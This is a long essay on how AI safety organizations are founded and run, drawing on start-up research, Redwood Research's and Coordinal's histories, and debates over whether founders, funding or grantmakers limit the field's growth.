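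By May 2016, 14% of all the companies had gone public or been acquired. Academic start-ups were 8.2 percentage points less likely to have done so, after adjustments for team size, location, founding year and other differences. That implies a rate of roughly 9% for academic start-ups and 17% for the rest. But academic start-ups had produced as many patents and raised about as much money as the others. Roche and her colleagues concluded that academics are as good at inventing but slower to bring an invention to market.

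Academics' companies may have lagged largely because they needed more time. A sale or listing took about five and a half years on average, and the youngest companies in the sample were less than four and a half years old when the researchers stopped counting. Roche and her colleagues think academics might tend to start with earlier-stage science, in which case some of their companies may have needed longer.

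They may also have had fewer possible buyers. Masclans found that science-based start-ups had up to 40% fewer potential buyers than other start-ups. Acquisitions of science-based start-ups created 20% more value in total, but the owners received 46 cents of each dollar of that value, compared with 61 cents for owners of other start-ups. So a low rate of acquisitions can partly reflect the market for a scientist's invention, whoever runs the company.

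Another possibility is that academics prefer the work they already know. Gaskell's *Why It's Hard To Succeed With University Spinouts* summarizes a study of 308 start-ups that had at least one academic founder and one patent. The more closely a company's patents matched the founder's own research, the less likely it was to raise $10 million within five years or to find a buyer. This is a concern for a company that needs customers, but much less of one for an alignment institute, which exists to pursue its founder's research.

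Famous scientists were an exception. Start-ups whose founders included a Nobel laureate, a member of the National Academy of Sciences or one of the world's most highly cited researchers did about as well as non-academic ones, and better than start-ups from professors who published a lot but lacked such recognition. This may be because outsiders trusted the famous professors more, or because those professors were more talented in ways that publication counts don't measure. Their start-ups made up only 5% of the sample, about 86 companies, so the finding probably depends on fewer than 20 sales and listings. It still gives some support to Coefficient Giving's quick grant to a Fields medallist, at least if the aim was to attract people and money.

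Roche and her colleagues compared founders but did not record who ran the companies. This matters because many academic founders never become chief executive, or don't stay in the post for long. For *How Knowledge Contexts Influence Entrepreneurial Strategy, Evidence from IPO Firms* (2025), Humphrey and Shin collected the career histories of the founders of 685 American companies that went public between 1997 and 2019, 397 in the life sciences and the rest in software.

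| Where the founders came from | Companies | Had a founder as chief executive at the listing | Staff working in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from universities | 104 | 25% | 57% |
| Universities and industry, or other mixed backgrounds | 367 | 53% | 44% |
| All from industry | 214 | 60% | 42% |

After Humphrey and Shin adjusted for industry, company age and other differences, founding teams made up entirely of academics were still 26 percentage points less likely than others to have a founder in charge. Mixed teams were much closer to industry teams on this measure. That fits the case for pairing a researcher with an operator, since the partner from industry might be able to lead.

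The 25% figure also affects how to read the comparison by Roche and her colleagues. If most companies founded by academics are run by somebody else by the time they go public, a poor record among academic start-ups doesn't necessarily mean that scientists manage badly. The scientists may have hired a manager too late, chosen the wrong one, or started from an invention that nobody could have sold quickly.

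Among the all-academic companies, those with a founder as chief executive had, perhaps surprisingly, a smaller share of their staff in research than those with a hired one. Humphrey and Shin had suggested beforehand that the few academics who keep the job may be unusually talented managers who behave like people from industry. Only about 26 companies were in this position, so the result is weak evidence for any theory. But if Humphrey and Shin are right, the scientists who still run their companies when they list on the stock market are a poor guide to what would happen if more scientists ran companies.

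### The case for keeping the founder

Some studies have found that companies do better under founders. The Scientist's *The Founder Effect* reports that Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, then at Ohio State University, compared 2,327 large US public companies. The shares of the 361 that founders still led, including the medical device company Boston Scientific, did nearly 11% better than the rest in 1993–2002. After he controlled for size, age, industry and other factors, the gap shrank to a little over 4%. The founder-led companies also spent nearly 9% more on research and development.

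These founders had kept their jobs through every stage at which boards usually replace a founder, so they were probably very good. Selection makes founders look good in old companies, just as it makes hired managers look bad in young ones. An investor could reasonably buy shares in a large company because its founder still runs it, but a board that is unsure about a first-time founder learns little from these proven ones.

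Sudden deaths provide better evidence because boards don't choose when they happen. Humphrey and Shin cite a 2020 study by Lee, Kim and Bae, who found that companies produced far fewer patents after a founder-CEO died suddenly. Lee and his co-authors think founders attract more scientists and engineers and encourage them to do riskier, more exploratory work. They did not find that founders spent more on research. The study of premature deaths in American start-ups, which showed the value of strong early teams, also found that losing a founder cut employment and revenue much more than losing another early employee.

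These studies probably exaggerate the harm a board would do by replacing a founder with six months' notice, because when a founder dies, nobody has looked for a replacement, the staff are grieving, and whatever the founder had not written down is gone. But they do show that founders contribute something hard to replace quickly, and an alignment institute needs its leader to attract researchers.

Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, studied senior managers who left young British companies. A government policy supported businesses in certain areas, which gave some managers better jobs to go to, and the companies they left did noticeably worse. This result and Ewens and Marx's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the British companies lost managers whom other employers wanted to hire, while the American companies replaced founders when good executives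 became available. Losing a leader hurts a company, and whether it gains overall depends mostly on who comes next.

### What an alignment organization can take from this

In biotech, the founder's job can be divided over time instead of between co-founders. A scientist can start the company, then hand it to a manager when it outgrows what the scientist can run. Of the listed companies whose founders all came from universities, three-quarters had someone else as chief executive. These companies survived long enough to list, so they don't show how many academic companies collapsed before finding a manager. But they do show that an organization can succeed without a founder who can both lead the research and run a company of a hundred people. An alignment founder might need only enough management ability to reach fifteen or twenty staff.

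Wasserman's finding about success also seems likely to apply to alignment institutes. A grant that lets an institute grow from 10 people to 50 changes the leader's job at least as much as finishing a product does. The natural time for a board to ask whether the founder should keep running the institute is therefore just after a success like this, though few people will want to raise the question then.

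But a plan to hand over a company depends on finding someone who can run it. The American start-ups could recruit from big, well-managed companies. The study's appendix lists 59 incoming executives who came from IBM, 57 from Oracle and 43 from Hewlett-Packard. The investors helped too, because they had contacts in the industry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prominent Investors Do Startups a Favor by Booting Their CEOs* (2016) describes research in which investors' experience, reputation and industry relationships helped to explain when they replaced a chief executive.

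The alignment field has no equivalent of IBM from which an institute could recruit a leader, and some organizations in the field have searched for one for a long time. A board without a good candidate should expect results closer to Wang's than to Ewens and Marx's. It could also look outside the field, as LawZero did.

Founders of nonprofits also have less reason to step aside than founders of companies. If a founder owns 20% of a company worth $10 million and a hired chief executive doubles its value, the founder's share rises from $2 million to $4 million, which partly makes up for losing the job. A nonprofit founder owns no shares, so the only reward is the satisfaction of seeing the work go well. Many people in AI safety would feel that satisfaction, but they would also be giving up status and freedom.

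Nobody has much power to make a nonprofit founder step aside, either. Cirne lost his job as Wily's chief executive because he needed money and the investors wanted board seats in exchange. A nonprofit founder can often accept a large grant and keep a board of friends, so Wasserman's trade-off between money and control barely exists there. That leaves the institute without the pressure that gave Wily a better chief executive. Funders could create some of that pressure by making a large grant conditional on a few independent directors. Alignment companies with investors, such as Apollo and the AI security start-ups, are much closer to the companies in these studies.

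Even an independent board has less evidence of whether an alignment institute is succeeding than it would for a company. Ewens and Marx could tell which start-ups had succeeded by whether they had been acquired or gone public. A biotech company's directors also learn when a drug fails a clinical trial, whether or not they understand the biology. An alignment institute may spend three years on a mistaken theory of deception and publish well-regarded papers the whole time. Its directors have to notice the problem themselves, and often only one or two of them could judge the theory. They could pay outside researchers to review the agenda every couple of years, and could talk privately to staff who leave, but what they learned would be easier to dispute than a failed trial.

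A hired chief executive is a greater risk where nobody can measure success. Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that founders are more closely tied to an organization's identity than later managers are, and that its strategy often changes when founders leave. A company's owners can judge the change by its effect on profits. The successor at an alignment institute might double its budget by switching to whatever work funders and AI companies currently want, and the institute would look healthier even if it had dropped the research question it was founded to answer.

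## Can researchers learn to manage after they have founded an organization?

Few alignment nonprofits have anyone who can make the founder step aside, and fewer have a good replacement available. So a founder who can't manage will usually have to learn on the job, and their mistakes will affect the staff.

Hobbhahn thought in 2023 that founders could learn to manage. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he wrote that good management mostly depends on whether an organization prioritizes developing its own managers. He suggested starting with the basic advice in management books and then experimenting. He also thought that many people he knew who had never led research could run an agenda for three to ten people, after making many mistakes at first.

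He called his management experience very limited, so this was more of a prediction than a finding. It has held up reasonably well in his case. In 2026 Apollo Research still listed him as chief executive, alongside a chief operating officer, a chief governance officer and separate groups for science, governance, products and infrastructure. But he may have been a good manager from the start, or his colleagues may do the parts of the job he is bad at.

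### What a founder has to learn, and when

Founders need different management skills as an organization grows. The staff sizes in the table are rough estimates based on the histories of a few organizations, and nobody has measured them.

| Skill | Staff size at which it first matters | Why it is hard for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising one person | 2 | Doing the work is often quicker than explaining it |
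| Hiring | 2 to 5 | The founder learns months later whether the choice was good |
| Giving bad news | 3 to 10, or sooner if co-founders separate | The listener's job may depend on it |
| Delegating the research itself | 6 to 10 | Other people will make choices the founder wouldn't have made |
| Managing managers | 12 to 20 | The founder hears about most problems second-hand |
| Stopping a project | Any size, but much harder above about 5 | Several people may have joined because of the project |

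Many researchers have supervised a student or an intern before they start an organization, so supervising one person is often familiar. Supervising several people at once is harder. If each researcher needs half a day of a supervisor's week, a founder with three staff spends 30% of the week on supervision, and one with eight spends 80% and has little time left for research.

With 20 staff, the founder could make four of them managers, each supervising four researchers. The time the founder spends on supervision falls to 40% of the week, but supervision across the organization still takes the equivalent of two full-time jobs. The founder also has to judge how well the four managers supervise, and a manager who is causing a problem is unlikely to report it.

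Giving bad news is probably the management skill that research prepares people for least. Researchers often criticize each other's work, but a harsh review of a paper doesn't threaten anyone's livelihood. A founder has to tell an employee about poor performance early enough for them to improve, and clearly enough that a later dismissal doesn't surprise them. Waiting is tempting because the employee's next result might solve the problem.

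The difficulty of coordinating also grows faster than the staff. Four people form 6 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 12 people form 66 and 20 people form 190. One reader of *There should be more AI safety orgs* used to think that expanding existing groups was better than starting new ones. After talking to people at a few of them, the reader decided that growing was much harder than it looked, partly because bigger organizations take longer to change direction.

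The operations specialist who warned that researchers end up running operations themselves thinks the trouble starts as soon as an organization has more than two people. Without regular meetings where everyone learns who is doing what by when, all coordination has to go through the founder. The specialist also says founders tend to hire for the most visible gap, although a researcher's most useful hire is often someone to take over operations.

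Founders may also have to give up habits that worked when the organization was small. The co-founder of the nonprofit Hive became its executive director in 2025 and expected strategy, fundraising and decision-making to be the hardest parts. The co-founder was surprised by how much of the job involved unlearning a founder's instincts, which had worked well until Hive grew.

### How Redwood grew and shrank

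Redwood Research is the best case to examine because both its leaders and its critics have publicly discussed the leaders' mistakes. Redwood began its first research project in mid-2021, with Nate Thomas as chief executive and Buck Shlegeris as chief technology officer. That October, its leaders said on an online forum that they had ten staff and wanted to grow into a lab that did lots of alignment work.

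In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in mid-2025, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined a few months after the start, gave their own history of what followed. Shlegeris said Redwood began with six or seven people and planned to double its technical staff every six months, which would have taken it from six people to 96 in two years. It completed the first doubling by January 2022 and almost completed the second by that summer, when it had about 20 people including interns. By late 2023 it had four full-time staff.

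Shlegeris now calls the plan foolish, but says it seemed natural at the time. Funding was plentiful, talented people were arriving, and FTX was close to the height of its success. The founders had not yet managed many people, but they also expected to learn quite quickly to manage large amounts of safety research better than other groups.

Redwood's first project, which trained a model against deliberately difficult examples, didn't go very well. The team moved to interpretability and by December 2022 had become pessimistic about that too. Each change of direction left Redwood with people it had hired for something else. Shlegeris said that some of them wanted to leave, that he wanted some of them to leave, and that often it was a mixture of the two. He would tell people they could try to make it work, but that it would probably be difficult and he wasn't very optimistic.

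In 2023 the leaders also considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies. Staff who asked how secure their jobs were were truthfully told that nobody knew. This honesty was surely better than pretending, but it made Redwood a hard place to stay. Thomas moved mostly to other work, and for a while only Shlegeris and Greenblatt remained.

In the spring of 2023, Thomas gave his own explanation in a public reply to a group of anonymous critics. He wrote that Redwood's most important error so far was growing too quickly, which had strained leaders with fairly little management experience. He felt bad that some people's experience had been unexpectedly bad. He thought one cause was that Redwood had never said clearly enough what kind of research it wanted to produce, or tested whether it could reliably produce it.

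Cotra, from Redwood's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had raised the problem with Thomas several times. So had Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives and a member of Redwood's small board. Thomas went ahead because he worried that if Redwood waited for perfect clarity in such a confusing field, it would learn more slowly and give fewer people a chance to contribute.

An organization's growth rate affects how well its founder can learn to manage it. If an organization doubles every six months and nobody leaves, half of its staff at any time have been there for less than six months. A founder who needs six months to tell whether a new researcher was a good choice will have doubled the staff by then. If the organization doubles every two years instead, only about 16% of its staff are that new, and the founder can correct a bad hiring habit before repeating it many times.

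### What the critics said

The critics agreed that Redwood had grown too fast and thought it lacked senior people. By their count, around ten people had left by the spring of 2023, some of them in several rounds of layoffs. They thought experienced machine learning researchers would have caught weak plans earlier and saved Redwood at least two disruptive changes of direction. They also criticized a training programme that temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people for interpretability projects, and said they had heard that many of the projects had too little mentoring.

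Their most serious complaints were about how Redwood treated its staff. They had heard of several people who lost their jobs, sometimes with little warning, after a personal problem or a conflict at work made them less productive for a while. Some trial periods lasted months, the longest four, and people on trial felt constantly evaluated. One person replied that an automated email was the first sign that their short contract had ended early. After talking to Shlegeris, the same person put this down to a communication problem.

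These accounts are second-hand, and the critics left out details to protect their sources, so outsiders can't check most of them. But several describe a founder failing to give bad news early and clearly, which is what one would expect from new managers who were hiring this fast. The critics had also heard that Redwood was changing who managed the research team and beginning to give people two months' notice or feedback. If so, its leaders had learned something, though only after their mistakes had hurt some of their staff.

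Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended its choice of problem. He said anyone could tell a convincing story afterwards about why a failed ambitious project was bound to fail. He thought the mistake was in execution. After the first paper on the project, the team spent several months on simpler versions of the problem and made less progress than it wanted. He thought it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two months. Part of the delay came from not knowing the existing research well, and he expected Redwood to be a lot faster the second time.

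If Steinhardt is right, Redwood's leaders, like Apollo's, stopped too late partly because they misjudged the research. A management course would not have taught Redwood's leaders that the problem delaying them for a few weeks was already a standard one.

### Did Redwood's leaders learn?

Redwood seems to have done much better after it shrank. In late 2023, two or three people wrote its first paper on AI control in about four months. AI control means safety measures meant to work even if an AI system is trying to get around them. Greenblatt thinks the work went fast because a very small number of people took responsibility for everything. Shlegeris also thinks they were lucky, since the setting they chose turned out to be easy to study.

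The follow-up, which tested the same idea on AI agents that take many actions in a row, took 16 or 17 months. Shlegeris said it took that long partly because people came and went, many were inexperienced, and for part of the time only one person worked on it full time. He also said that he had built a poor first version of the test setting and that Redwood didn't prioritize improving it until late in the project. He was still fairly happy with the paper, and many of the people who worked on it have since become productive in the same area.

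Redwood's leaders had learned to prefer a small team, but not necessarily to run a large one. The second project suggests that they still found it difficult to hand a research problem to less experienced people. Greenblatt credits his habit of owning everything himself for the first paper, but that habit would be a problem for someone directing five projects.

Redwood's later growth is a better test of whether its leaders learned to manage. By mid-2025 it had 12 full-time employees and a larger number of interns and temporary fellows, and it planned to grow further. This time the leaders already had a research direction that other people wanted to work on. Shlegeris's main advice was to work out what you want to do and what you are good at before hiring a lot of people. He had chosen the interpretability work partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, and he regretted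 this because his real strength was thinking about how AI development might go and what would help.

If he is right, Redwood's problem in 2022 was partly a lack of research vision, and the management trouble followed from it. Even a skilled manager would have struggled to keep 20 people busy and happy on an agenda that the leaders were about to drop. But Shlegeris also said he found it confusing to know what general lessons to draw, and one organization's experience isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

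He also offered a different explanation. Redwood had talked seriously about hiring two established safety researchers, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, and he thinks either would have made a larger staff work far better. Greenblatt was less sure, because Perez had less experience in 2022 than he has now and would have needed strong opinions about what to change. Still, the founders and their critics both thought that Redwood needed more senior people. A founder who hires someone able to supervise others doesn't have to learn to manage as quickly.

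Recruiting is a skill in itself. Shlegeris said he didn't feel confident enough to pitch Redwood to the Anthropic staff he would most like to hire, and Greenblatt wondered whether they ought to pitch more aggressively, as company bosses do, while still saying only what they believe. Researchers who are used to stating their doubts may be bad at pitching, and it isn't obvious that they should try to improve by stating fewer doubts.

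### Coordinal and the founder with no staff

Unlike Redwood, which had too many people to manage, Coordinal Research never grew beyond its founders. One of them had finished MATS in 2024, left a job as a machine learning engineer and joined Catalyze Impact's programme. They planned a platform where a researcher could describe an experiment and have AI agents run it. Coordinal stopped work in early 2026, and that founder published an account of the failure in May.

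Coordinal's founder worked with three partners, one after another, in a little more than a year and separated from all of them. The first partnership began at Catalyze and ended in January 2025. The founder thinks the two later separations were right but should have come sooner, and remembers ignoring a gut feeling about the fit. So the founder had to learn to give bad news when the organization had only two people. Everyone seems to have behaved well, but each separation took weeks of legal and administrative work.

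The founder also kept building for far too long without showing anyone. In February 2026 a friend tried the product and couldn't work out how to use it. In the same few weeks, the founder raised the system's average score on a set of AI research tasks from 0.547 to 1.624, spending about $30,000 on computing. Funders can understand a result like that, but newer AI models were already matching it by then, and the founder wished the work had started six to ten months earlier.

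A manager would probably object if an employee spent a year on a product without showing it to users. Coordinal's founder had no manager and, after each separation, no partner either. The founder was head of the organization, research engineer and cloud engineer at once, and nobody was in a position to say that one of those jobs should wait.

The founder also blames the funding. Coordinal raised $125,000, which after computing and contractors could have paid two Bay Area salaries for at most six months. The post-mortem argues that grants that are too small can do net harm, because they keep a founder going without enough money to do the job. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience. That budget included a half-time chief operating officer, so the founder had evidently decided by then to hand over some of the work.

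More money earlier might have given the founder time to learn to manage, or it might have paid for another year of building something that nobody had tried. The founder's own list of mistakes makes the second outcome plausible. A funder could have reduced that risk by asking for a demonstration to outside users every three months.

### What learning on the job costs

Managing takes time from the founder's own research. Suppose a founder spends half of each week managing five researchers who would otherwise not have worked on alignment. The field loses half of the founder's research and gains the work of five people, so it benefits unless the founder's research is worth more than ten times that of each employee. If the founder is still learning to manage and the team gets only half as much done, that threshold falls to five times. Many good researchers would be below it, but a few exceptional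 ones might not be, and funders are keenest to back those few.

The calculation depends heavily on what the five would have done otherwise. Hobbhahn would fund junior groups because most members would otherwise not work on AI safety, and he adds that some might even join teams making AI more capable. He therefore thinks little is lost even if more than half of new organizations fail. But if the five would have joined a well-run institute, a badly run new organization wastes their time as well as the founder's.

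He applied the same reasoning to Redwood in 2023 and called it mostly a win, because even on the worst interpretation it had produced a lot of talented researchers. The money wasted on turnover may also have been modest. The critics estimated that junior and mid-level engineers earned $150,000 to $250,000. If each of ten departures wasted three months of pay at $200,000 a year, the total would be $500,000, less than 8% of the roughly $6.6 million a year Redwood was spending on its own research and operations.

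But that sum doesn't include the harm to people who burned out or lost a job without warning. Some of them may have left the field, and others may never have joined it. News of a founder's early mistakes spreads quickly in a field with a few hundred researchers, and the critics knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, thought about leaving or turned down work there because of its culture and lack of diversity.

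Some founders also stop. Thomas moved on to other work, and Coordinal's founder is now pessimistic about starting organizations in current conditions. After 18 months, that founder knows how to incorporate a company, run payroll and end a partnership while keeping the friendship. Those skills would be useful in a second attempt, but there may not be one.

Researchers could learn some management before they found an organization. Hobbhahn himself says that in normal circumstances it is smarter to join an existing organization, get mentoring and build it from within. Neel Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to do his own research. He had never managed anyone when he took over its interpretability team after the previous leader stepped down. He told the podcast interviewer Wiblin that he hadn't known whether he would be good at managing, and that he thinks it has gone "reasonably well".

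Nanda is judging his own work, and he inherited a team inside a company that already had recruiters, a payroll and other managers to ask for advice. A founder has none of this at first. Still, his example suggests that a good researcher can learn to supervise people without having shown any earlier sign of that ability, which is encouraging for the early rows of the table. However, an institute that hires slowly may go years without a team for a would-be founder to lead.

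### Help that founders can get now

Alignment founders can get more help now than Redwood's founders could in 2021. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* announces a page that lists fiscal sponsors, incubators, investors, articles and tools. Nonlinear has offered free coaching to people who run or are thinking of starting an AI safety organization. Impact Ops gives hands-on help with operations, and AI Safety Founders runs an online community. Hobbhahn has offered to share Apollo's internal guides to hiring, management and the research process, under some conditions.

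Much of this help is for people who are just starting. But founders are likely to need the most management help a year or two later, when they have eight staff and one is doing badly. By then an incubator's programme is over. Coaching could fill the gap if it lasted that long, and a fiscal sponsor that already handles employment matters might be well placed to offer it.

None of these programmes seems to have published evidence that founders manage better afterwards. Catalyze's participants estimated how much time the programme had saved them, which doesn't show whether they became better managers. Coordinal's founder speaks warmly of Catalyze and learned there what building an organization might involve, but still made most of the mistakes listed above.

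Thomas's experience also shows that advice alone can fail. Two well-informed people, one of them on his board, advised him and did not persuade him. A founder who is wrong about growth usually has reasons for it, and a coach has no power to stop the hiring. An agreed limit might work better. For example, the board and the founder could decide in advance that the institute will not hire its next five people until it has given each of the last five a six-month review. The founder could still argue for an exception, but only before the offers went out.

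Testing whether coaching works would be fairly cheap but slow. Suppose 40 founders agreed to take part, and researchers offered coaching to 20 of them at random, then a year later asked every founder's staff how well the founder managed them. A study this small would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations, enough for the average coached founder to do better than about four in five uncoached founders. The study would probably miss a smaller improvement, which could still be well worth paying for. Either way, the staff's answers would be useful to the founders' boards, especially before the next round of hiring.

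## Do scarce founders limit how many organizations the field can have?

Learning to manage helps the field only if the founder can also get money, staff and a question worth working on. If one of those runs out first, finding or training more founders adds no organizations. In a simple model, the number of new alignment organizations in a year, *N*, is the smallest of five limits:

*N* = min(*F*, *M*/*c*, *G* × *k*, *S*/*s*, *A*)

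*F* is the number of people able and willing to found an organization. *M* is the money available for new organizations, and *c* is what it costs to start one. *G* is the number of grantmakers, and *k* is how many new organizations each can investigate and support in a year. *S* is the number of senior researchers willing to move, *s* is how many each organization needs, and *A* is the number of agendas that deserve a new organization.

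Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 30 founders, enough money for 100 organizations, enough grantmakers for 40, enough senior researchers for 35, and 60 good agendas. The field gets 30 organizations, and the number of founders is the limit. If 20 more founders appear, the field gets only 35 organizations, because the other 15 founders have no senior researchers to hire. Doubling the money would not add any organizations in either case.

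Each limit would leave different signs.

| Limit | What you would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Founders | Grantmakers with time to spare, unspent money, and experienced researchers with good agendas but nobody to start an organization around them |
| Money | Funders turning down founders they rate highly, and good organizations cutting staff |
| Grantmakers' time | Long queues, calls for proposals that close early, and unspent money |
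| Senior researchers | New organizations with money but nobody to lead projects, and capable juniors without jobs |
| Agendas | Founders crowding into a few topics or asking funders what to work on |

Almost any limit except money would leave money unspent, so unspent money can't show that founders are scarce. The time applicants wait for an answer is more informative, because if founders were the limit, anyone with a good proposal would get a quick answer.

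The model oversimplifies in one respect, because some inputs can be turned into others. A grantmaker can spend time looking for founders, and a senior researcher may become one if offered a good salary.

### Is money still short?

Scarce founders probably did limit the number of organizations in 2023. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one included people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method and based his guess on applications to Apollo, the people he had seen training programmes and AI companies reject, and conversations with employers.

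If the places were the 100 to 500 jobs Hobbhahn thought existed, his estimate is consistent with anywhere from 200 to 10,000 employable people. Even the low end would mean that employers lacked something, which could have been money, founders or supervisors for new staff. He thought AI safety was underfunded.

Funding has grown greatly since then. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, puts donations to AI safety at around $9 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone plans to give more than $1 billion in 2026, up from about $400 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author, so the guide's case for becoming a grantmaker deserves some caution, but its spending figures are probably right.

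That is an increase of about 2.5 times in one year, while the number of technical organizations was growing at about 24% a year up to 2025. New organizations take time to appear, so the gap may narrow. But funders are now complaining about too few good applicants, which suggests that money was not the only thing holding founders back.

Philanthropic funding is likely to grow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has since listed at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values at $112 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their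 shares until spring 2027.

Most of this money will go to other causes. But if 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving plans to spend in 2026.

The same fortunes could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter shared an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who are behind much of the field's existing funding, also have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. So money may not limit the number of organizations in 2026 but could in 2028, when founders who start now will be asking for their second or third grant.

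Money is also still scarce for some kinds of work. One commentator argues that research charities have plenty while organizations that mainly lobby governments do not. Coefficient Giving also declines to fund some broad types of project, and founders with such projects may find very little money elsewhere.

### Do grantmakers run out of time first?

A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. They spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If those people distribute $1 billion in a year, each handles an average of $17 million to $33 million. The former grantmaker regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. This would hardly ever happen if a shortage of founders were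 what limited the number of organizations.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, made the same complaint in May 2026. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Hiring one fewer usually means the money sits in an account for another year. He was advertising for grantmakers, which is a reason to expect some exaggeration. But Coefficient Giving had extended the application deadline because too few people applied, and it often hires fewer grantmakers than it planned.

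At $30 million per grantmaker and $5 million per new organization, one grantmaker could start six organizations a year, and 45 grantmakers could start 270. The field seems to start low tens. The calculation is badly wrong for several reasons:

- Much of the money goes to renewing and expanding existing organizations.
- A few very large grants can account for most of what a grantmaker moves.
- Headhunting founders uses up a lot of staff time.

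It makes more sense to count a grantmaker's weeks than dollars. Suppose a grantmaker works 46 weeks a year and uses a third of them for advice, hiring and strategy, the share the former grantmaker reported. If half of the remaining 31 weeks go to renewals and ordinary applications, about 15 are left for creating new organizations. If each search for a founder takes five weeks and half of the searches fail, the grantmaker starts one or two organizations a year instead of six. The share of time for renewals and applications, the search length and the failure rate are invented, but even large changes to them would keep the result well below six.

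At 1.5 organizations each, 45 grantmakers would still start almost 70 a year, which is more than the field seems to get. Probably many grantmakers do little headhunting, or the searches take much longer than five weeks. Long searches could also be a result of a shortage of founders, because a search takes longer when there are fewer people to find.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and sometimes helps choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't believe that money had to sit idle. In a reply of 17 May 2026 to *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million:

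- Palisade, which studies dangerous AI behaviour
- Apollo
- METR, which measures what AI systems can do
- MATS
- Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders already direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss the five individually but gave four reasons why good organizations can still be short of money:

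- They want other funders besides Coefficient Giving, and other funders' money is scarcer.
- They could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar.
- Their need is recent, and Coefficient Giving can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- They are waiting for a decision on a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate soon.

Only the last two support his claim that grantmakers' time is the limit. The first is about money, and the second is about how high Coefficient Giving sets its bar. He also answered the comparison with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. As far as he knew, that fund almost entirely responds to applications, while his team would spend most of the time gained from the new hires on strategy and on creating new grantees. That seems fair, since it may be easy to tell that METR deserves more money but hard to create another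 organization like it.

The exchange is some evidence against the claim that founders are the limit. All five organizations already have leaders, so if they could absorb another $50 million, the field could grow for a while without new founders. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year, so the funding gap may be smaller.

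A different commenter doubted that there were too few grantmakers. He guessed that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 make grants, which is 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organization has 10 staff, each grantmaker looks after about three organizations, and some of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio should include people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. The commenter still disagreed, saying that not everyone can be a funder and that if there is plenty of money, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

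The former grantmaker thinks that founding and expanding ambitious organizations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and that the choice may be close for a senior person who could do either. Somebody with experience of running an incubator told Muehlhauser that founding one organization yourself is usually more effective than getting others to found a couple, because it's hard to pass on a vision. If funders and new organizations want the same people, hiring a grantmaker may sometimes leave the field with one fewer founder.

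Muehlhauser accepts that founders are also a bottleneck for projects his team creates, but says grantmakers can find more founders by spending longer looking for them. Much of his team's success has come from people outside its networks. So the supply of founders depends partly on how much time grantmakers have.

Slow funding decisions can also reduce the number of founders. 80,000 Hours describes how Coefficient Giving gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organization. Both had other offers, and one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. An outsider would then have blamed a shortage of founders, when the field was actually short of people to review their proposal in time.

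Coefficient Giving seems to have changed its emphasis during 2026. In May it described grantmakers as the bottleneck. By September it had finished a hiring round, opened Project Tailwind and described "top talent" as the bottleneck, adding that institutions need founders. The bottleneck may have shifted because the technical team had tripled within a year. But each time, Coefficient Giving was advertising for the kind of person it called scarce. It also warns founders that it may stop taking submissions if too many arrive, which suggests it doesn't think its staff have time to spare.

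### Are there enough senior researchers and agendas?

Training programmes produce junior researchers much faster than the field can supervise them. The spring 2026 review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. MATS and a few other programmes report that about 80% of their alumni stay in AI safety, though the reviewer thought the true share was probably lower. Even if only half stayed, the field would gain at least 1,000 juniors. At five juniors per supervisor, it would need at least 200 more supervisors that year. The organizations on the September 2025 list had only about 620 technical staff in total, many of them junior.

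The list leaves out many people at AI companies and universities, some of whom will supervise the new researchers. But the shortage is real, and the employers MATS interviewed reported it too.

Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that new organizations would give potential mentors somewhere to learn to mentor. He wrote that all great mentors started as juniors, and that many fairly junior people would already be good mentors, for example because they had managed people in another field. He added that other potential mentors worked at large companies where they had little reason to take on newcomers.

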